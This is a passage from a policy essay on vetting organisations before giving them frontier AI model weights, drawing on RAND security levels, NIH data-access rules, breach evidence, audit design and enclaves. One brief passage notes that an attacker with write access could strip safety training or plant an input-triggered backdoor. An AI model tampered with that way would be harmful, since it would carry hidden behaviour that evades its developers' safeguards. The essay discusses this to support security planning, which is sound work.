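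Giving weights to a recipient also conflicts with RAND's higher security levels. The SL4 benchmark includes a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights, so a developer that believes a model needs SL4 can't hand over an ordinary copy. RAND discusses customers who run a model on their own premises, which could be compatible with SL4 if sealed hardware kept the weights out of the customer's reach. At SL3, RAND requires suppliers that could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the organisation itself, and the same rule makes sense for recipients.

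RAND didn't write the levels as a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A developer can therefore be more confident that a recipient would stop ordinary criminals than that it would stop a major intelligence agency.

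RAND designed the levels to fit developers' own safety policies, which called for stronger security around more dangerous models but hadn't yet specified the measures. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme for RAND in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They kept the five classes of attacker, renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, and added five parallel levels for the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. They think most frontier developers may already follow the practices in the two lowest of the new levels.

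The extension matters to a developer choosing recipients because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Its expert contributors also judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including those that rely on exposed passwords, misconfigured systems or former employees. They were rating threats to techniques rather than weights, but a recipient's forgotten account would be just as useful to someone trying to steal the weights.

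### Why reading and writing weights carry the most risk

RAND's levels start from the attacker. The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues starts from what an outsider can do with the model. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and advice from 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Its central table rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. A rating of "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. These are some of the ratings:

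| Kind of access | Theft | Accidental exposure | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Access that continues after permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reading weights and other internals | High | High | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing weights and other internals | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | High |

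Reading the weights rates high for theft because a person who can read them can copy them instead of reconstructing the model from its answers. It also rates high for accidental exposure because someone might leave the file in misconfigured cloud storage. Changing the weights lets an attacker remove safety training or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. These changes stay in the model, whereas a prompt that bypasses its safeguards works only for that session.

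Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they considered only closed models that outside evaluators test, usually on systems the developer controls. A recipient with its own copy can both read and change the weights, so the risks in the last two rows both apply. The RUSI table marks access that continues after permission ends as "not applicable" to reading, but that rating would need to change because a recipient with its own file can go on reading it indefinitely.

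The controls in the report are technical, procedural or contractual. The technical ones include hardware login keys, credentials that expire automatically and environments that prevent users from exporting data. Procedural controls include reviewing logs, screening staff and closing accounts when people leave. Contracts can require an evaluator to destroy data, report breaches and stop using the model on a fixed date.

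One of the contractual controls requires an assessment of an evaluator's "security posture", the overall state of its defences, before it gets access. This is close to the entry test that a weights scheme needs. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on joint security standards, but they don't specify the assessment's questions. They also make the developer alone responsible for every technical control, which works while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once a recipient has a copy, it has to operate most of those controls itself, so the assessment before access matters much more.

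### Standards a developer could borrow

A developer doesn't have to write the whole assessment itself. Four existing schemes cover much of the same ground.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Main gap for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-171 | Controls for organisations outside the US federal government that hold its sensitive but unclassified information, including controls on access, logging, incidents and physical protection | Depends on the body that requires it | No specific rules on copying model weights |
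| CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification) | Whether Pentagon contractors meet security requirements; Level 2 follows SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds protection against persistent, capable attackers | The contractor, an outside assessor or the government, depending on the level and contract | Built for defence contractors |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation identifies its security risks, chooses controls and keeps reviewing them | An outside certification body | The organisation has a lot of say in which systems and controls the certificate covers |
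| SOC 2 | A company's controls over the security of its services; a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period | An independent accountant | The report may cover a different service from the one that holds the weights |

SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the easiest to connect to RAND's levels. RAND includes the measures in SP 800-171 in SL3, along with those in CMMC Level 3, which the Pentagon was still defining in 2024. An applicant that meets SP 800-171 therefore meets some of SL3's requirements, but it may still let every researcher download the weights.

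Certificates from any of these schemes are useful only if they cover the machines that hold the weights. A company could earn an ISO 27001 certificate for its payroll and customer records while keeping the weights on a research server outside the certificate's scope. The developer should ask for the document that defines the scope and check that the server is in it. The developer also needs to know whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches, not just whether the requirements look sensible.

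### How the NIH uses a security standard

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already ties access to sensitive files to one of these standards. Users of human genetic data from controlled-access repositories such as dbGaP, a precedent that Özcan and colleagues cited, must protect the data in accordance with SP 800-171 (NIH, 2024). Users outside the United States who can't do so may follow ISO 27001 and its companion ISO 27002 instead.

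The rule took effect for new agreements on 25 January 2025 and applies to older ones when they are renewed. It covers 20 repositories and applies whether or not NIH funds the research, according to the University of Michigan's *NIH Issues Update on Genomic Data Sharing*. From 2 April 2025, new and renewing users had to attest that they comply, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *NIH GDS Security Standards Update*.

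*Modification of Original dbGaP Authorized Access Forms* (Currie, 2025) describes a change NIH proposed to the application form. Previously, an official certified that the institution would follow NIH's best practices and that its own security policies were sufficient. Under the proposal, the lead researcher and the official would each tick a box to attest that the systems holding the data meet SP 800-171 or the ISO equivalent. Applicants who use a cloud provider also have to name it and state its security standard. The change is small but useful because an inspector can compare a server with a published list of requirements, whereas an official's opinion that security is "sufficient" is hard to disprove.

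The attestation is much weaker than an inspection. The institution assesses itself, according to the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices for Users of Genomic Controlled Access* (2025). It can also attest while some controls are missing, if it has a plan to add them. That flexibility is reasonable when a strict deadline might interrupt medical research across the country. It would be a mistake for frontier weights, because a thief could copy them before the institution finished its plan.

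However, a weights scheme should copy the scope of the NIH rule, whose attestation covers only the systems that store the genetic data. A university with thousands of poorly managed computers could still qualify if it kept the data on a separate, well-protected system. At Michigan, lead researchers have to consult the university's IT staff before they attest, so people who understand the systems take part in a decision that a researcher and a lawyer might otherwise make alone.

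NIH combines the standard with other conditions. Researchers who build software tools on the data must report violations or unauthorised releases within 24 hours and follow up within three business days, according to the *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024) from COGR, an association of American research institutions. NIH holds the repositories to a different standard, the "moderate" set of controls in NIST's SP 800-53 (NIH, 2024). In April 2025, NIH barred access from countries that the US government considers a security concern.

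Falvella (2026), NIH's chief information officer, wrote in *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* that until recently most research institutions did not have to follow specific security standards, which made them easier targets than hospitals or government agencies. NIH had approved institutions for years before it asked them to meet this standard.

### Eight things an inspector can check

A developer could combine these sources into eight conditions for receiving weights. The thresholds below are illustrative and should be stricter for a more dangerous model.

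| Criterion | What the recipient must have | How an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | A register of every copy, including backups, and approval by two people for any new one | Search the storage for large files and compare them with the register |
| People with access | A short list of named people who each need the weights for their work | Compare the list with the permissions on the system |
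| Network isolation | No connection to the internet, or a hard limit on outgoing data | Try to send out a large dummy file |
| Logging | A record of every access that the people using the weights can't edit | Open a test file, look for the entry and then try to delete it |
| Staff exit | Access that ends on a person's last day | Compare recent leavers with active accounts |
| Incident reporting | Notice to the developer within 24 hours of a suspected loss | Run a drill at night or at a weekend |
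| Deletion | A fixed date for wiping or destroying every copy | Watch the staff do it and compare the disks with the register |
| Right to inspect | Visits at short notice for as long as the recipient holds the weights | Visit |

An inspector can check most of these in a day or two by looking at the system. The dummy file check is a simple version of a test RAND recommends at SL4, in which software inside the protected system repeatedly tries to send data out.

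How many people should have access to the weights depends on the work. At SL3, RAND would let up to 50 people use an isolated network with direct access to the weights and up to 20 make copies. Those limits are for developers, and a recipient with one project should need far fewer. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

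Deletion is the hardest condition to verify. An inspector can watch a technician destroy a disk but can't see a copy that someone made months earlier and took home, so the evidence for deletion comes mostly from the earlier controls. If the weights have always been on an isolated machine, and a reliable log records no copying, destroying that machine's disks probably destroys the last copy. If 20 people could download the file freely, a certificate of deletion is little more than a promise. UK Biobank couldn't get such certificates from about 700 institutions.

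A contractual right to inspect also does little unless someone uses it, so a developer should budget for inspections before deciding how many recipients to approve. If it can afford 20 visits a year and wants to visit each recipient twice a year, it can approve at most ten.

It would be tempting to add up the eight results and admit anyone with a high total. But attackers choose the easiest way in, and RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A perfect log on the main server won't help if someone steals an unprotected backup. If $L_i$ is the security level that a recipient reaches on criterion $i$, its overall level is at most the lowest of the eight:

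$$L \le \min(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_8)$$

A recipient that reaches SL4 on seven criteria but SL1 on staff exit is therefore no better than SL1 against a former employee who still has a working password. This rule is less harsh than it may seem on an applicant with a single weakness, because the applicant can usually fix the weakness and ask the inspector to return before the developer hands over the weights.

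### Three applicants, sorted three ways

Suppose three organisations apply for the same weights.

The start-up has $200 million in the bank and 80 employees, none of whom works on security. It plans to keep the weights in its ordinary cloud account, where 30 engineers could download them. The university laboratory belongs to a famous institution and has a budget of $3 million a year. Ten researchers would use the weights on the laboratory's own server, and the doctoral student who manages the server also controls the log. The small firm has six employees and earns $1 million a year. It would keep the weights on a machine with no network connection, in a locked room that opens only when two people are present. Three employees would use the machine, and the director, who isn't one of them, would control the log.

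A wealth test puts the start-up first, the laboratory second and the small firm last. An affiliation test like AlphaFold 3's admits only the laboratory, because the other two are commercial companies. An inspector using the eight criteria might find the following:

| Criterion | Start-up | University laboratory | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Fail: any engineer can make one | Fail: students keep copies on their own machines | Pass: one copy in use and one in a safe |
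| People with access | Fail: 30, most of whom don't need it | Pass: ten named researchers | Pass: three named employees |
| Network isolation | Fail | Fail: the server is on the campus network | Pass |
| Logging | Pass: the engineers can't edit the cloud provider's log | Fail: the student can edit it | Pass |
| Staff exit | Fail: old accounts stay open for weeks | Pass: the university closes accounts promptly | Pass |
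| Incident reporting | Fail: nobody is on call | Pass: the university's security staff answer at night | Fail: nobody is on call |
| Deletion | Fail: it can't list its copies | Fail: it can't list its copies | Pass |
| Right to inspect | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The small firm passes seven, the laboratory four and the start-up two, the reverse of their order by wealth. The example shows how a wealth or affiliation test can miss differences that an inspector would find quickly. It doesn't show that small firms are usually more secure. A real one could easily be the worst of the three, and a richer start-up with a good security team could be the best.

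None of the three should receive the weights yet, but each now knows what to fix. The small firm needs someone to answer an alarm at night, and it could pay a security company to do this. The start-up has enough money to buy a separate machine and hire people to look after it. The laboratory might be able to keep the weights on a system that its university already runs under SP 800-171 for genetic data. Its affiliation would then be a real advantage, because it would give the laboratory access to better security.

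Even after that repair, the small firm would fall short of RAND's SL3, which calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if that is more. The firm has only six employees. But headcount is arguably itself a proxy, since a large developer needs a large team to protect thousands of machines and the firm has only one that matters. RAND also accepts that an organisation may reach the same goal in a different way.

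But the missing staff would have done useful work, such as looking for new weaknesses and investigating odd entries in the log. The firm's isolated machine also doesn't prevent burglary or bribery. A criminal gang with RAND's $1 million budget could offer one of the three users several years' pay. The rule that two people must be present would make it harder to act on the bribe, unless the gang bribed a second user too. A cautious developer might therefore trust the firm with a model that criminals would find only moderately useful, but not with one that a foreign state badly wants.

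### Why a purpose check is still necessary

The eight criteria measure how well an applicant can keep weights from other people, but give no evidence of what the applicant itself plans to do with them. Suppose the small firm's owner secretly works for a hostile government or a criminal gang. The firm could honestly meet every criterion, because its owner would also want to keep rivals and the police away from the model.

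Good security can even make misuse harder to notice. A machine with no network connection can't send the developer a live record of users' requests to the model, so the developer learns about misuse only when it inspects the logs or sees the harm.

A developer therefore needs to ask separately what the applicant wants the weights for, why hosted access wouldn't be enough, who will do the work, and who owns and funds the organisation. NIH similarly has applicants for genetic data submit a research use statement as well as the security attestation, and limits access to approved researchers and uses, as Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* explains. Hurel and colleagues include vetting third parties among their controls against harmful use. At SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors, who might otherwise press an organisation to weaken its security.

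Both checks should cover the applicant's location, because a government could compel access to the weights. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

Anyone can write a plausible statement of purpose, so the developer should compare it with what the recipient later does. If a laboratory received the weights to study how the model represents grammar, its logs should mostly show researchers examining activations. An inspector who found thousands of requests for phishing emails would have good reason to end the agreement.

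## Do security assessments predict fewer breaches?

The eight criteria are more obviously relevant to weights than a bank balance or a university post is, but they have to meet the same standard. Organisations that do well on security assessments appear to have fewer breaches, but there seem to be no randomised trials, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell insurance, security ratings or compliance services.

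### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has five basic technical controls, such as keeping its software up to date. For the ordinary certificate, the organisation assesses itself and someone checks its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of its systems.

Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). That figure came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency behind the scheme. NCSC later put the difference at 92%, citing the company that provides free insurance with the certificate. NCSC and the company both have an interest in the scheme's success,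 and neither comparison appears to adjust for how careful the certified organisations were before they applied.

Careful organisations are probably much keener to apply for certification. In early 2024 just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. In a survey by Pye Tait Consulting, current and former holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. Getting certified may have made the holders more worried, but most of them also thought they would have put the controls in place without the scheme.

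This kind of self-selection could explain the whole difference in claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and certification doesn't affect either figure. If 95% of certified organisations are careful but only 30% of uncertified ones are, the certified group will have a claim rate of 1.45%, about 80% lower than the uncertified group's 7.3%.

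This would be a serious problem for a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory. A developer choosing recipients only needs to know who is careful, so even a certificate that prevents no breaches could help, as long as careless applicants don't get it. But as with any proxy, careless applicants have a reason to get the certificate once the developer requires it, and they can fake a form more easily than a working control.

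The evidence on ISO 27001 is thinner, and there seems to be no good study of whether certified organisations have fewer breaches. Gandal, Moore and colleagues note in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that Toftegaard found ISO 27001 had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators.

In *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), Malliouris and Simpson found that companies' share prices tended to fall after ISO 27001 certifications (76 cases) but rise after Cyber Essentials certifications (145 cases). *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found a rise after ISO 27001 announcements (111 cases). Investors may have been reacting to the cost of certification or the contracts it could win, so neither study provides much evidence about breaches.

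### Which controls go with fewer incidents?

Organisations often improve their security after a breach, so those with the most controls can look the least secure. Angst and colleagues found that American hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Kwon and Johnson looked at the order of events and found that hospitals that had invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

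Gandal and colleagues dealt with this problem unusually well. They used a compulsory survey of private firms with more than ten employees. The Israeli government ran it in 2020 and 2021, and 81% of the firms it contacted replied. Firms reported which of 20 security controls they used and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months. The survey also asked whether they had implemented security guidance the government had issued in June 2017. Firms that had fully implemented it had probably improved their security before those 12 months, so the researchers used this answer to separate earlier improvements from reactions to an attack.

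They analysed the 993 firms that knew about the guidance. In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents, but after the correction they had fewer. For the riskiest firms, which were large, sold online and used cloud services, adopting six basic controls cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six included two-factor login, prompt updates and encryption. For large firms that used cloud services, going from 13 of the 20 controls to 18 cut the estimated chance from 81% to 58%.

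This is the strongest study of the subject, and neither an insurer nor a security company produced it. But it counted both successful attacks and attempts that a firm had to deal with. The method also assumes that firms that followed the guidance had fewer incidents only because they had more controls. They had about one more control on average (15.8 against 14.7), yet 42% of them reported an incident, compared with 49% of the other firms. If they were also more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, the study overstates the effect of the controls.

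Insurers and brokers have records of claims, which academics rarely see. Marsh McLennan, a broker that sells cyber insurance and security advice, compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. Its report, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, divides the claim rate of companies without a security control by the rate of those with it, so a ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or report a possible one.

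| Control | Ratio | Companies with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A team that monitors logs and alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| Aiming to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sending staff fake phishing emails every year | 1.76 | 89% |
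| Aiming to fix critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but only 4% of companies lacked it. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 40 companies, and a few more or fewer claims among them would change the ratio a lot. A company without such a common control probably has other weaknesses too, and because Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, the ratio may partly reflect those weaknesses.

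The two rows on fixing flaws show the same problem. Fixing high-severity flaws quickly has a higher ratio than fixing critical flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. This is probably because companies that hurry to fix even the lesser flaws are unusually careful in general. Companies that required two-factor login for administrators were slightly more likely to have a claim than those that didn't, perhaps because likely targets had adopted it first.

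Marsh McLennan's 2025 update, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, found smaller differences. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Those with phishing-resistant two-factor login were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with a weaker version. For each additional 25% of an organisation's computers running software that detects intruders, the likelihood of a breach was a further 10% lower.

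*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. Two employees of Coalition, a cyber insurer that had produced one of the studies, wrote the review. It found the strongest evidence for reducing the number of ways into a network and for fixing flaws quickly. It concluded that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one. For example, Microsoft found that two-factor login cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but in the Marsh McLennan data even companies that used it broadly had a ratio of only 1.44. One explanation is that organisations leave gaps when they introduce it.

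General competence can also make a control look more effective than it is. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with two-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Two-factor login doesn't help anyone restore files after an attack, so its users were probably better prepared in other ways. This is somewhat useful to a developer, because a control can be a sign of a careful recipient even if something else prevents the breach. But an inspector needs to see the control working, since a questionnaire answer doesn't show how well the recipient runs it.

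### Can you judge security from outside?

Some companies rate an organisation's security without its cooperation, by collecting data about its systems over the internet. Bitsight, one of the best known, gives scores from 250 to 900.

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (2021), by the academics Choi and Johnson, compared Bitsight's scores with breaches at American hospitals between 2014 and 2019. They matched 257 hospitals that had reported a breach with 331 similar ones that hadn't, and used scores from before each breach. Each extra point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, so an extra 100 points would correspond to about 45% lower odds. Their method adjusted for lasting differences between hospitals, such as size and teaching status, but not for changes in a hospital's technology.

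The estimates are imprecise, though. A hospital with a score of 400 had an estimated 38% chance of a breach in a year (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 74%). Most hospitals scored between 600 and 780, where the interval included zero. The paper gives two different ranges for low-scoring hospitals, 14% to 33% in its abstract and 38% to 49% in its discussion. The probabilities are too high for hospitals in general, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample in which nearly half the hospitals had had a breach.

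In a larger commercial study, Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents from 2018 to 2021. It found that 14 of Bitsight's measures were correlated with incidents, most strongly the speed of fixing flaws. Marsh McLennan didn't let Bitsight see the incident records, which is reassuring. But Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* doesn't give the size of any effect, and a tiny correlation can be statistically significant in such a large sample.

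Outside ratings are cheap and hard for an applicant to refuse, but they miss the most important part of a weights assessment. A scanner can't detect a machine with no network connection, which is one of the best places to keep weights. The small firm in the earlier example might have a badly configured website and still protect the weights well. A low score would justify asking questions before an inspection, but not rejecting the applicant.

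### Can organisations assess themselves?

The Pentagon has used self-assessment for years. Contractors that handle its sensitive information must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. A contractor that meets them all scores 110. Each missed requirement subtracts points, and the total can fall below zero. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) treats scores from "medium" and "high" assessments, which government assessors do, as more reliable than scores from "basic" ones, which contractors do themselves.

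Until recently the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own word that they met its cybersecurity requirements and checked only some contractors, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently meeting the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That finding led to the CMMC programme.

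The best test of self-assessment would compare contractors' own scores with the government's scores for the same systems, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. The available evidence is less direct:

- In a survey for CyberSheath, a company with a commercial interest in compliance, contractors' average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reported that their confidence in the scores fell over the same period.
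- Of surveyed contractors that had been through an outside assessment, 63% said they passed the first time, according to MeriTalk. The other 37% presumably didn't, although nearly all contractors had hired outside help to prepare.
- Another vendor, Kiteworks, found that 96% of contractors were confident in their scores but only 29% could fully support them. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* counts a government-authorised platform as part of that support, and Kiteworks sells a platform for this purpose, so the 29% deserves some suspicion.

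American hospitals that took federal money for electronic records had to attest that they followed security rules, including a requirement to analyse their risks. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* reports that when the government audited health organisations in 2016 and 2017, 86% had not done a thorough risk analysis and 94% fell short on managing risks. The audits covered more than hospitals, so these figures are not the share of hospital attestations that were false, but they suggest that many organisations attested without doing the required work.

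Two universities have paid settlements over their statements about security. In October 2024 Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million. The Department of Justice alleged that it had failed to meet SP 800-171 under 15 contracts involving the Pentagon or NASA, and had misstated when it would fix the gaps. In September 2025 Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000. The department alleged that a laboratory had gone without antivirus software, and that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that didn't exist. The settlements did not establish liability, and neither case depended on a known theft of data.

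The government brought these claims under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The act also gives whistleblowers a share of the money. The insiders who started the two cases included a former chief information officer at a Penn State laboratory and former members of Georgia Tech's security team. They knew things that an official could not have learned from a score of 98.

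### Would these results carry over to weights?

Most of the incidents in these studies were accidents or attacks by criminals seeking money or personal records. Cyber Essentials was designed to address common attacks that use tools anyone can find online. Frontier weights also attract states, and controls work less well against attackers who have picked a particular target. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a Google study in which login checks on a user's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but 76% of targeted ones, so the share that got through was four times as large for targeted attacks. A foreign intelligence service would probably do better than the attackers in that sample.

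Insurance claims are also a poor measure of undetected theft. A company notices ransomware because the criminals demand money, but a spy who copies weights has reason to stay hidden. A control that prevents ransomware could therefore reduce claims without making weights harder to copy.

Even a large reduction in breach risk may not be enough to justify sharing weights, because a single stolen copy is a total loss. If 20 recipients each have an independent 5% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss is about 64%. If an assessment cut each recipient's risk by 80%, to 1%, the chance would still be about 18%. An insurer would welcome that result because it would pay 80% fewer claims, but a developer might still decide not to share the weights.

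Most of the evidence also predates models like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find thousands of previously unknown flaws. Fixing known flaws quickly has been one of the best predictors of fewer incidents so far, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

A developer therefore learns more from a failed assessment than from a passed one. Failing is a good reason to reject an applicant, but the developer would need to have skilled attackers test any applicant's security before trusting it with a model that a state badly wants.

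### How to make an assessment harder to game

An organisation can close old accounts the week before an audit and let them pile up again afterwards. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, called compliance a "point in time check" and said it "doesn't equal security". There are at least four ways to make such gaming harder.

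| Method | What it makes harder | How a recipient might get round it | Burden on a small recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | Inflating a score | Hire a lenient auditor, or show it only the best systems | High: fees and preparation |
| Unannounced test | Tidying up for a visit | Delay the inspector at the door | Low: some disruption |
| Continuous monitoring | Relaxing after approval | Leave a machine out of the monitoring | Medium: software, and someone to answer alerts |
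| Penalties | Lying on purpose | Bet that nobody will find out | Low if honest, apart from legal advice |

Auditors also need to be checked. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that every authorised CMMC assessor met all the requirements. An auditor who depends on applicants for income also has a reason to be lenient, as TRUSTe did. A developer could reduce both problems by choosing the auditor, rather than letting the applicant choose, and occasionally having a second auditor repeat the assessment.

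Unannounced tests of organizations that hold model weights probably give the most security for the effort. Most of the eight criteria take very little time to check, and a recipient that doesn't know the test date has to keep its controls working all year. The Federal Select Agent Program already allows such tests.

Continuous monitoring is harder to combine with isolation, because an isolated machine can't send reports to anyone. One compromise is a link that carries only log entries, with a hard limit on how much data it can send per hour. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would allow a useful log, but leaking a large model at that rate would take decades. The developer would still have to make sure that someone read the log.

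Penalties work best when insiders have a reason to report false statements. A developer's contract can't create a law like the False Claims Act, but it could require recipients to tell staff how to contact the developer, forbid retaliation and offer a reward for evidence of a false statement. Rewards might prompt some baseless complaints, which an unannounced inspection could resolve.

### What about small applicants?

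The Pentagon's experience shows how expensive assessments can become. It had planned to require outside assessments under CMMC more widely from 10 November 2026. In July it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) that it was suspending that step but keeping self-assessment. In September it told its contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts too. For now it relies on contractors' own scores and government-led checks, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that a task force had outlined possible reforms.

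The main complaint was cost. The Small Business Administration, which represents small firms within the government, estimated that certification cost a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. The Pentagon had earlier estimated $4,042 to $117,768 for the assessments alone. If the Small Business Administration's estimates are right, most of the expense remains even without an outside assessor, presumably because the firm still has to install and document the controls.

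There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were around 100 and that experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands. A scheme for sharing model weights with a few dozen recipients would need far fewer assessors, but they would have to be more skilled.

The small firm in the earlier example earns $1 million a year, so a $593,800 bill would take more than half of its income. A security test that only rich applicants can afford would in effect restore the wealth test. One way a developer can reduce the cost is to limit the assessment to the systems that hold the weights, as the NIH does for genetic data. The firm has one such machine, and a two-day inspection of it would cost much less than a review of the whole business.

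The developer could also pay for the inspection. Even $100,000 per recipient is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. Having the developer pay would keep the auditor independent of the applicant, though a developer eager to sign up customers might not want a strict auditor. A government or charitable fund could pay instead, particularly for academic research.

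Installing the controls is a bigger expense, but small laboratories could share it. If ten laboratories used one secure facility that cost $600,000 a year, each would pay $60,000. They could also work from a single copy of the weights, which would give thieves one site to attack instead of ten. But the facility would have to control access for ten groups of users, and an outage or breach would affect all of them. A laboratory that needs the weights alongside its own confidential data might not be able to use the shared facility.

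The other option is to set a lower standard. Cyber Essentials has only five controls, partly because each extra one would make certification harder and more expensive, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. That is sensible for a scheme meant to reach millions of ordinary businesses, and a similar test might be enough for a model that would cause little harm if it leaked. For more dangerous weights, a developer should help small applicants with the cost but hold them to the same standard, because a thief could do as much harm with weights stolen from a small organization as from a large one.

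## Can weights be shared without relying on the recipient's trustworthiness?

Wealth tests, credentials and inspections are all ways to predict what a recipient will do with a file it can copy. A developer could instead limit what the recipient can do. It could deliver the weights in a form that only approved software can read, let researchers work on them remotely, or bring researchers into a supervised room. These arrangements still require trust, but they change whom the developer has to trust and for what.

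### How a trusted execution environment works

Encryption protects weights well in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for large AI models.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, gets around this by decrypting the weights only in a part of the computer that the rest of the machine can't read. Not even the operating system or an administrator can look inside. A typical design works like this:

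1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the recipient the file, but not the key.
2. The recipient's machine starts an approved program inside the enclave. The program can load the model, take in questions and send out answers.
3. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program at all. It puts the hash in a report and signs the report using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
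4. The enclave adds a temporary public key to the report. Anyone can use that key to lock a message, but only the enclave can unlock it.
5. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, it locks the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
6. The enclave unlocks the key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the model.

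The recipient can use the model but never has a readable copy. If the recipient swapped in a program that saved the weights to disk, the hash would change and the key service would not send the key.

The protection also has to cover the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the computation, and a frontier model is too large for a single enclave. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, encryption now covers the links between the main processor and the GPUs and the links among the GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA has published a design for running proprietary models this way in a customer's own data centre, so that the developer keeps control of the weights and the customer keeps its questions and answers private.

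An enclave lets the developer keep some of the control it would lose by sharing an ordinary copy. The key service can log every request and refuse later ones, so a recipient whose permission has ended can't restart the model. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when someone needs to load the weights.

The approved program can also enforce usage rules. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests making every request pass through access controls, safety filters and logging. The recipient couldn't delete the filters, because that would change the hash. This could reduce misuse without the developer reading anyone's questions, though people can still phrase harmful requests in ways a filter misses.

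### What the developer still has to trust

The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a signed report is worthless if someone has stolen the signing keys or hidden a flaw in the chip. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with enclaves is that hardware is hard to audit.

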